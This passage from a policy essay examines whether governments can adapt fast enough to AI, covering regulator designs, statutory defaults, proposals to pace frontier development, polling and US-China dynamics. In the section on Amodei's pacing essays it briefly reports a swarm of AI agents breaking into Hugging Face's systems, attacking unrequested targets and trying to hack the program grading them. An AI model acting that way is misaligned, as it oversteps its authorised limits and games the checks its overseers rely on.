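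In November Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation called STABL to study such questions. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports a first test, in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. METR estimates that AI is already responsible for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Both findings can be right if AI makes researchers much faster but cannot yet replace them. But legislators can take only limited comfort from this, because the models will have improved a great deal by the time a bill becomes law. For that reason, STABL plans to repeat the test regularly.

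The founders of STABL also want governments to do more than the word "normal" suggests. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. Kapoor and colleagues now write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The statements are compatible because the first concerns control of the technology and the second concerns how courts, regulators and professions keep up with its uses. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials take years. Many people stop at identifying that bottleneck, while the founders of STABL also ask how regulators could speed up testing. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they don't expect institutions to manage that change without serious reform.

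### AI among markets and bureaucracies

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, doubt the premise for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that people have misunderstood what AI is, and that large language models are a social technology, like markets, bureaucracies and democracies. These institutions produce and use simplified summaries of society, which Farrell and Shalizi call coarse-grainings, because no person or office can take in everything that happens in a large society. A price reduces what buyers and sellers know about a product to one number, and a census reduces millions of lives to a set of tables. A large language model similarly summarises an enormous body of human writing in a form that people can query.

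In this view, AI is the latest stage of what proponents call the Long Industrial Revolution, not a new species that might take over. People have lived through such upheaval for two centuries, and have often described markets and bureaucracies as monsters with minds of their own.

The theory helps governments predict where AI will fail. Developers train a model to do well on average, so it does worse in rare situations, with small groups of people, and with anything really new. Its output may not show that it is less reliable in these cases. A ministry that relied on such models to detect problems would tend to miss the unfamiliar ones.

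This history, though, is weaker evidence that institutions can adapt than it seems. Farrell and Shalizi describe enormous shocks, and call for the kind of political coordination that accompanied earlier stages. Societies also absorbed industrial technology by building new institutions. The United States opened its first public railway in 1830, and in 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, its first independent regulatory agency, to deal with the railways. The Supreme Court then took away the commission's power over rates, and Congress restored it only in 1906. These changes were made through ordinary legislation under the existing constitution, but the commission made decisions that nobody in the federal government had made before, which counts as restructuring. The precedent suggests that institutions can change, but the process took 76 years, which is quite discouraging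 about their speed.

### Waiting for the problem to take shape

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects rapid AI progress. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that he put the chance of general superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90%. But he still thinks that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to problems once people feel them.

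Ball's main reason is that regulation creates path dependency. Once a rule exists, companies organise themselves around it and interest groups defend it, even if the forecast behind it turns out to be wrong. Some AI laws, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and he expects those thresholds to become outdated. He would rather regulate companies according to their spending on research and development, which they already record accurately because it is tax-deductible. He also thinks that a government needs far more confidence in a forecast than a private investor does, because it imposes the consequences on millions of people. But he makes exceptions for measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers.

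Ball has followed his own advice. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025 after a new generation of "reasoning" models had impressed him. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, so California's legislature responded to a change in the technology in about twelve months using its ordinary procedure.

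Reacting works well when harm builds up gradually and a government can undo it. It works badly when the evidence is a catastrophe, because by then it is too late to prevent the harm. For biological weapons, Ball proposes combining many imperfect defences, including monitoring how people use AI, screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for outbreaks. These would have to be in place before an attack, so even he wants government to act early against threats it can define clearly.

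An unprepared government may also react in ways that change who holds power. In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), Ball imagines a United States with a large drug industry but no drug regulator, where officials boast that they don't license medicines. Then a company warns that its new cancer cure is lethal at a slightly higher dose, and the government has to improvise the kind of control it said it would never have. The parable is about how Washington treated the most powerful AI models in 2026. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, criticises Washington's reliance on emergency export controls and closed-door pressure in the same events, and proposes a security review agency with statutory powers. If a government always reacts by emergency order, decisions move from the legislature to the executive, so refusing to reform can cause displacement just as easily as ambitious reform can.

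Ball does not defend existing institutions for the long run. He favours government-chartered private bodies that would check AI companies much as supervisors check banks, which would change who makes some regulatory decisions. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Ball also expects AGI to transform government itself, perhaps leaving politicians to make decisions at the top while automated systems carry them out. He argues for waiting partly because he sees little point in extending old institutions that people may soon be able to replace.

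### Many small decisions

In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, doesn't want governments to look for a master plan. The title comes from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann about surviving nuclear weapons and climate engineering. Von Neumann considered banning dangerous technologies and abolishing war, but expected neither to work. He put his hope in sensible measures taken day by day or year by year.

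Watney gives an example of why fixed plans are risky. Two or three years ago, AI safety researchers generally wanted developers to include alignment research in training text, so that models would understand what people wanted from them. Many now want it left out, because models can also learn from it how to evade safety measures. A law requiring developers to include it would now be making things worse.

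So he would invest in institutions that can notice such changes and act on them. The US government's AI testing centre would need about $84 million a year to carry out the AI Action Plan properly. Kornbluh puts its actual budget at about $10 million, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Watney also wants a better-equipped Congress, a reserve of engineers with security clearances, and an investigator of AI accidents modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board.

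Very little of this is restructuring. With more staff and better information, the same people still make decisions by the same procedure, and the transport board can only recommend changes. *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, similarly recommends reporting requirements and information-gathering powers that governments could introduce now without seriously hindering innovation. These would bring E forward by giving officials good evidence sooner, but they would not shorten P, the time that policymaking itself takes.

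A weakness of this approach is that small decisions only help if there are enough of them. A legislature that took 39 months over each one, as the EU did with its AI Act, would make about three in a decade. Watney acknowledges this difficulty, writing that many of the usual ways institutions evolve will break down at the speed AI may bring, and that governments may have to fit a decade of trial and error into a few years. Governments had much more time to adapt to nuclear weapons. They took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric tests, and about twenty-five to assemble the main treaties and agencies.

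Some of his ideas for going faster would change who decides. For example, technical institutions could grow outside government, free of its hiring and spending rules, and join it later if a crisis made that necessary. Even von Neumann, who could easily be mistaken for a defender of muddling through, thought new political forms and procedures would be necessary.

Legislatures usually leave policy almost unchanged for years and then change it very quickly, a pattern political scientists call "punctuated equilibrium". Within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik in 1957, the United States had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. Watney expects similar moments with AI, and wants experts to have draft laws ready for them. That seems wise, but a law that Congress passes in a panic makes a large change and may be wrong, so the outcome depends heavily on whether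 the resulting agency can revise it afterwards.

### A regulator with room to act

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama offers a general theory of why governments lose the ability to adapt. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he described the United States as a "vetocracy", in which so many legislators, courts and interest groups can block a decision that the government struggles to act. In an earlier paper, *What Is Governance?* (2013), he pictured the quality of government as an upside-down U, rising and then falling as officials gain more freedom. An agency with too little freedom has to follow detailed rules that don't fit the case in front of it, and one with too much answers to nobody. The best amount of freedom is greater when the staff are more competent.

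For AI, this theory favours a regulator with a short mandate, expert staff and the power to revise technical standards without going back to the legislature. Such an agency would restructure policymaking only modestly, as the Clean Air Act of 1970 did for fuel additives, and would shorten P for every decision within its mandate.

A strong regulator can be slow too. Watney, who wants more capable agencies, thinks American nuclear controls went too far and made new power stations almost impossible to build for a generation. Ball fears that a central AI regulator would end up protecting jobs instead of preventing disasters, because therapists, screenwriters and other professionals would lobby it to keep AI out of their work. Legislatures usually guard against this kind of capture by adding hearings and reviews, but Fukuyama thinks American government has too many of these.

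The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) discusses a possible AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government commission. Such a regulator could hire experts at industry salaries and change its rules quickly. But it would also give public decisions to an organisation that depends on the companies it regulates, so creating it would be a larger restructuring than creating an ordinary agency, and those companies could probably capture it more easily.

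### Kornbluh's design

Kornbluh's proposal of 30 November 2026 is more detailed and tries to address both delay and regulatory capture. She thinks the usual American method, in which Congress passes a vague law and an independent agency interprets it, was already failing because of industry influence and slow procedure. The Supreme Court has since ruled that judges should decide for themselves what a law means instead of accepting an agency's reading, and that presidents can dismiss the leaders of most independent agencies without giving a reason. A vague AI law would therefore leave the regulator exposed to pressure from the White House and legal challenges from companies. Her design combines parts of several bills and state proposals.

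Congress would write AI companies' main duties into statute. Developers of the most powerful models might have to keep a working off switch, report safety incidents and test dangerous models in sealed environments. Congress could impose these duties through ordinary lawmaking, without restructuring institutions. Duties set in statute are harder to correct, but a duty to be able to shut a model down should go out of date more slowly than a threshold for computing power.

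A developer would have to show that its model met safety standards, as drug makers do for new drugs, and independent testers would verify this. One bill would have the government assign the testers so that companies couldn't pick a lenient one. The testers would check a model before its release or before broad use inside the company. Checking internal use matters because, as METR found at Anthropic, some of the most important uses of AI happen where outsiders can't see them. This requirement does restructure policymaking, since a company that now decides for itself whether to release a model would need someone else's approval.

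Senator Mark Kelly's framework would give technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish standards that define levels of hazard for AI and set the safeguards for each level. The hazards would include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Biologists already classify laboratories in a similar way. At the current rate, AI's time horizon would grow about threefold in six months, compared with about 2,000-fold in the 39 months that the EU's AI Act took. This comparison somewhat understates how long the framework would take, because it leaves out the time Congress would need to pass the law.

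Kornbluh also wants an expert agency with its own source of funding, specific duties and firm deadlines. If the agency missed a deadline, default rules in the statute would take effect automatically. This is restructuring because it would permanently change how fast the government decides and what happens if it misses a deadline.

Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules. Lead in petrol shows why this might work. In 1973 an environmental group sued the Environmental Protection Agency for taking too long, and a court gave the agency thirty days to decide whether to regulate lead. The agency issued limits soon afterwards. But American courts generally require plaintiffs to show that they have been injured or soon will be, which is much easier with polluted air than with the risk of a future accident. State attorneys general may have an easier time. Giving citizens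 and attorneys general the power to enforce the rules makes officials answerable to more people, so this too counts as restructuring.

Developers would also become liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen, with heavier penalties for wilful violations. Courts have long handled such claims and can apply the law to harms that legislators never thought of.

If a president told the agency to do nothing, the default would still put a rule on the books, and outside enforcers could file private lawsuits to enforce it. Either mechanism would achieve little alone, but together they let policymaking continue when the executive is slow or hostile.

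### What a default does to delay

In most legislatures, the status quo continues when members can't agree on a new rule. A company that dislikes a proposed rule can therefore benefit from prolonging the argument even if it never wins, because every extra hearing or lawsuit is worth money to it.

Suppose that following the regulator's standard would cost the company c a month, and following the default in the statute would cost d. Without a default, each month of delay saves the company c. With one, each month of delay after the deadline changes its costs by

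d − c

If d is larger than c, the company now loses by delay, so it has a reason to help the regulator finish and might hand over technical data it would otherwise have withheld. The same reversal happens in the legislature. People who want controls need a majority to pass the law, but once the default takes effect, their opponents need a majority to remove the controls. Slow procedure still protects whatever already exists, which now includes the controls.

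In the late 1970s, the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of bargaining by studying school budgets in Oregon, where a default budget applied if voters rejected the school board's proposal. In some districts the default was too small to keep the schools open, and boards there could win approval for larger budgets than voters would otherwise have chosen. So whoever writes the default has a great deal of power over the final decision, even if the default never takes effect.

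Kornbluh's precedent is hazardous waste regulation. In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency eighteen months to write its main rules, and the agency took about three and a half years. In 1984 Congress provided that if the agency failed to set treatment standards for certain wastes by a fixed date, companies could no longer dispose of them on land, an outcome neither the agency nor industry wanted. The agency issued its standards for solvents and dioxins just before the deadline in November 1986, and signed the last major set on the day of the final deadline in May 1990. For an intermediate deadline, when the consequence of missing it was much milder, the agency left many wastes without standards. This is only one programme, but the results roughly fit the theory.

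A harsh default doesn't always produce agreement. In 2011 Congress told a special committee to aim for at least $1.5 trillion in savings. If the savings came to less than $1.2 trillion, the default was automatic cuts to military and domestic spending. Both parties were supposed to hate the cuts too much to let them happen. The committee still failed to agree, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress later loosened them several times.

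AI raises two further difficulties. First, the regulator might prefer the default. If the default bans a type of model outright, officials who favour a ban can get one by missing their own deadline. Second, the default has to be in the statute from the start, so it is the part of the design most likely to be out of date when it is needed. This mattered less for solvents, whose chemistry changed very little between 1984 and 1986. A sensible AI default would therefore have to be simple and temporary, such as requiring outside testing before release until the regulator publishes something better.

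### Getting reform through the old procedure

Kornbluh's deadlines begin only after Congress has passed the law, and her design cannot set one for Congress itself. Watney's agencies need appropriations, and the kind of regulator Fukuyama's theory supports would need a statute. If AI moves too fast for existing procedures, there may also be too little time to reform them.

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that reformers should expect resistance as well as delay. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, he describes how the dockworkers' union took only months to defeat an attempt to automate American ports, even though the economic gains were plain and rival countries had already automated theirs. Leicht expects AI to put many more groups in the dockworkers' position, including white-collar workers who are richer, more numerous and more visible to politicians. He adds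 that fear of change can mobilise people who have no money at stake.

The dockworkers blocked a technology rather than a government reform, so the example supports the reply only indirectly. But the incentives are similar. Slow procedures give influence to committee chairs and to lobbyists who know how to use them, and both groups would lose some of that influence if experts set standards within six months.

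Such resistance also gives governments more time. If lawyers and dockworkers delay the use of AI in their fields, society becomes dependent on it more slowly and L moves back. Obstacles like these are part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion. Unfortunately, they do little to prevent misuse. A union can keep machines out of a port, but it can't stop a criminal from using AI to break into the port's computers.

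Timing is another problem. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects politicians to take ambitious proposals seriously only after human-level AI is in wide use. By then, unemployment and international tension may have made careful policymaking almost impossible. Shocks could prompt legislators to act, but so many may come at once that legislators don't know which to address first, and a late shock cannot give a government expertise it never built. Leicht therefore wants work on governments' capacity to begin now, while the debate is still fairly calm. Fukuyama is somewhat hopeful about the politics, and suggests in Bauer (2026), *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy*, that the years after Trump may bring civil service and permitting reforms that were previously out of reach.

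The reformers' best reply is that a law like Kornbluh's has to go through the slow procedure only once. If Congress took two years to pass it, AI's time horizon would grow about a hundredfold at the current rate, which is a serious drawback. After that, the regulator could update its standards every six months without another vote. Congress also moves faster when it is frightened. It created NASA less than ten months after Sputnik, and the Department of Homeland Security fourteen months after the attacks of September 2001. These cases make timely reform plausible, but in both, Congress acted after a shock that left the country still able to respond.

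## Why others would slow AI to the speed of institutions

A government that cannot make decisions faster could try to slow AI development instead. People who favour this think states don't have to rebuild policymaking, because the pace of AI depends on choices that companies, investors and governments could make differently. In the timetable E + P ≤ L, they would increase L rather than reduce P.

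How much slower AI would have to be depends on how much change a society can absorb while its legislature works. Suppose policymaking takes P months, and people can cope with AI's time horizon doubling k times in that period. The horizon must then take at least

P / k

months to double. The EU's AI Act took about 39 months. If Europeans could have coped with two doublings, a fourfold increase, the doubling time would have to be about 20 months, more than five times the current 3.6. A regulator that revised its standards every six months would need only three months, which today's pace already allows. Slower AI and faster procedure are therefore partial substitutes, and most of the slowdowns on offer are much too small to do the whole job.

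### The pacing essays

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. By September, he also wanted AI companies to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could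 take over much of the internet.

He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not want to halt training. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk and would give the public time to deliberate.

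In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general, but he still called stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had meanwhile delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

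Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that a six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

The speed limit would do more. Under Amodei's proposed law, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models, which would slow each round of AI building better AI. Lifland's group estimates that such a rule, if it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version,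 which would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimated delays come from a model with wide uncertainty, but even the longest is a small fraction of the time the EU took to pass its AI Act.

### Limits on superintelligence

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under their plan, AI companies would agree on a series of limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

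A limit needs something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. It is

perplexity = e^loss

where the loss is the average of −ln p, and p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of eight is about as unsure of the next word as someone picking from eight equally likely ones. Lower is better, so a limit would be a floor that companies agree not to go below until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

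In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published the company's own figures. But he pointed out that perplexity leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company that had reached the floor could keep making its models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning. He also thinks companies could game the measure fairly easily.

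Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use, which shows how hard it is to define a precursor. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

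### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans seem to want AI to move more slowly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of respondents gave answers to that effect.

| Pollster and dates | What it asked about | Share | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
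| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What companies should do about the speed of AI research: stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Whether companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI | 77% | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

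Differences in wording probably explain much of the spread. CBS and Quinnipiac polled a week apart, and both asked what companies should do, but Quinnipiac tied the slowdown to evaluating safety. Its result was 22 points higher, and 30% of its respondents wanted companies to stop altogether, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. Fox asked about the use of AI rather than its development, months before the Hugging Face breach. The Economist's question mentioned only "too quickly" and "too slowly", but 21% still answered that the pace was about right.

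Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it down, so only the CBS and Quinnipiac polls measure support for action. None of the five questions mentioned China or any other reason not to slow down. Still, the polls suggest that a slowdown would be popular, though less so among Republicans, and that most voters have not chosen the current pace.

### China and President Trump

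President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up his terms to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Days later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), although his administration had just set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

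The worry is that China will catch up if only the United States slows down. If both slow down, both are safer, but each would gain by secretly carrying on. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses this reasoning to explain why a one-sided slowdown fails. Anthropic has said much the same about companies, warning that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the pause Anthropic had in mind would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, and others would have to be able to verify it.

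One reply is that the United States can slow down somewhat because it is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about this and supports bills to tighten controls on advanced chips so that China falls further behind. But Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. That lead is easily enough for a six-week delay, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, unless chip controls widen the gap or China slows down too.

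Lifland thinks a deal with China is probably necessary, a conclusion Amodei avoids. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead allows. His group would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China clearly meant to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

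In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not obviously give a country military dominance, because factories, energy, alliances and engineers also matter. This is a fair objection to treating every lost week as a disaster, but it is less convincing if AI soon speeds up AI research, since a small lead could then grow quickly.

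### Companies agreeing to slow down

Competition law is a more immediate obstacle in the United States. Rival companies usually break the law when they agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to release weaker models looks rather similar. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

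Pachocki's version may carry less legal risk, since each company would adopt the limits on its own. But the limits are still meant to be common to all the companies, which is what the plaintiffs object to. A statute would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal.

A statute would also address the concerns of people who don't trust AI companies to set their own pace. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the complaints that followed, including that the industry was asking the government to stop work it could stop itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that companies might not stop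 on their own because one that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies find profitable. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If a few executives choose the pace, the public has no more say than before.

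### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that pacing has to be predictable and verifiable, and that one-off decisions to slow down are not enough. Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a violation at Anthropic can report it but can't fine anyone.

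Evaluators also depend on the company for permission to publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does offer the public data on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. This data would help a regulator if every company had to report it in the same way.

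Data centres are easier to inspect, and a treaty could limit how much computing power goes into training or research. But Kaplan reports that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms rather than more computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a rule that counted only the largest training runs could miss many models. Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. This would also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need computers to test them. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for such research. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from ordinary use on the same chips.

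### Shulman's case against pausing early

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that the timing of a pause matters more than most supporters realise. He was explaining why he had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, although he took the risk of extinction seriously.

He said a pause would be most useful when AI is close to automating AI research. Progress would then be so quick that six months for safety work rather than two could make an enormous difference. Governments would also be much more willing to act once they could see what AI had become. An early voluntary pause could use up the chance to pause then. Only the more worried companies would take part, so the least worried would gain influence, and the same would happen between countries. If chip factories and data centres kept growing in the meantime, the race could be even closer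 when development resumed. Asking for a pause also uses political capital that could go to less divisive measures, such as government supervision of AI companies.

Shulman was open to slowing AI down. He thought the best outcome might be an international deal to regulate the pace at the critical time, and he was much more sympathetic to a binding agreement among all the great powers. He ranked a race between large blocs second, with the leader far enough ahead to spend extra months on safety, and a close race between companies last.

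Much of his argument now supports pacing. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI, so the critical period may have begun. But Anthropic's delay is still voluntary and one-sided, the kind of delay he trusted least. It probably did little harm, if only because it was so small.

Some campaigners reject the idea that political will runs out with use. They think people need time to get used to a proposal, and that an accident will lead to a pause only if the public has already heard of the idea of pausing. Altman's change of tone fits this account reasonably well. After the Hugging Face breach, he said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare, an idea others had debated for three years. But one example can't settle the matter, because a failed pause could still discredit the next one. Rehearsing on a small scale seems to avoid most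 of that danger, and Lifland likes the 14-day wait partly because it lets Anthropic practise.

### Slowing AI as a form of restructuring

Slowdowns long enough to give institutions the time they need would change how government works, which a voluntary delay would not. Under Amodei's proposed law, the government could block a company from releasing a model, and even from training one or using it internally. An agency could also extend the waiting period well beyond 90 days. Giving government these powers would count as restructuring, as would the outside testing that Kornbluh proposes.

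The agency would also have to be quick. If the wait ends automatically after 60 days, a regulator that hasn't finished its review by then has in effect approved the model. But if the model can't be released until the regulator acts, slow officials could hold up a harmless one for years. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. Whoever makes those calls would have great power over some of the world's most valuable companies, which would have less time to appeal than regulators usually allow.

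An agreement between states would take longer to set up. The closest precedent may be the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based medium-range missiles. Each country let the other station inspectors outside one of its missile factories, and the United States created an agency to handle the inspections. These changes to government were small, and elections, courts and budgets went on as before. But the treaty came six years after talks began in 1981. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double 20 times in six years, growing about a million-fold. That figure is not a forecast, but a slowdown that began only after such talks would come too late.

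Lifland's plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards deals with this problem, but it requires taking the first step alone. Britain hopes to start sooner by seeking an international compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. Under either approach, governments would need to act quickly at first so that they could take more time over later decisions.

A state that wants to keep its ordinary procedures for schools, hospitals and taxes would probably have to accept new and faster ones for AI, so the claim that slowing AI forces no change goes too far. The change still looks worthwhile, because the new procedures would apply to a handful of companies and their computers, whereas unchecked progress could disrupt every ministry at once.

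### Would an autocracy find it easier?

Joining such an agreement is probably easier for an autocracy. A ruler can order companies to stop without risking antitrust suits or needing a legislature's vote. An American treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999. Presidents can make agreements without the Senate, but their successors can drop them just as easily, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

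The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that democracies are more likely to keep agreements, partly because outsiders can see what they are doing. The Soviet Union ratified the ban on biological weapons in 1975, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviets secretly ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Under the missile treaty, which did have inspections, both sides destroyed their missiles on schedule. The American government later accused Russia of testing a banned missile after the inspections had ended.

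An autocrat may not even know whether the country is complying with a limit on AI. Shulman mentions that local officials in Wuhan may have tried to delay news of COVID-19 reaching their superiors, and the managers of a laboratory that broke the limit would have similar reasons to keep quiet. Staff at American companies can sign petitions and talk to reporters at much less risk. Washington would therefore need inspectors more than Beijing would, because Beijing could learn of many American violations from lawsuits and newspapers.

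## Whether AI advisers could let governments keep up

Governments might need neither slower AI nor new procedures if AI could speed up their own judgement. An AI adviser forecasts, analyses and recommends, while people still make the decisions. In the timetable E + P ≤ L, a good adviser would bring E forward by helping officials notice problems sooner, and would shorten the part of P they spend gathering information.

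Carl Shulman makes the fullest case for AI advisers in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects AI to change mental work most, including the work that journalists, scientists, officials, politicians and voters do. He thinks AI could be especially useful on questions that people now treat as matters of opinion, such as what a foreign leader intends or what a new law will do. If the evidence gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, people who find it convenient tend to act as if it were certainly true, and their opponents as if it were certainly false. An adviser that reliably produced the 70% estimate would improve the decision even though it could not settle the question.

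### The pandemic with AI advisers

Shulman's main example is COVID-19, and he starts before the virus appeared. Public health experts knew that the 1918 flu had killed tens of millions of people, and SARS and MERS had shown that coronaviruses were dangerous. COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion of damage. If a pandemic like that has a 1% chance of starting in any given year, the expected loss is

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion a year

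Shulman thinks it would have been worth spending tens of billions of dollars a year, or even $100 billion, on prevention. Some of that money could have paid for a surveillance network able to identify the new pathogen when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

Local officials in Wuhan may have held back the bad news because a panic could have hurt their careers. Shulman would give AI advisers to both national leaders and local officials. National leaders would use theirs to work out what was happening from newspapers and conflicting local reports, and to forecast how much an outbreak could harm the country and the Party's reputation. The Wuhan officials would get recommendations based on the interests of the country as a whole. Following that advice would give them a good excuse when their superiors got angry.

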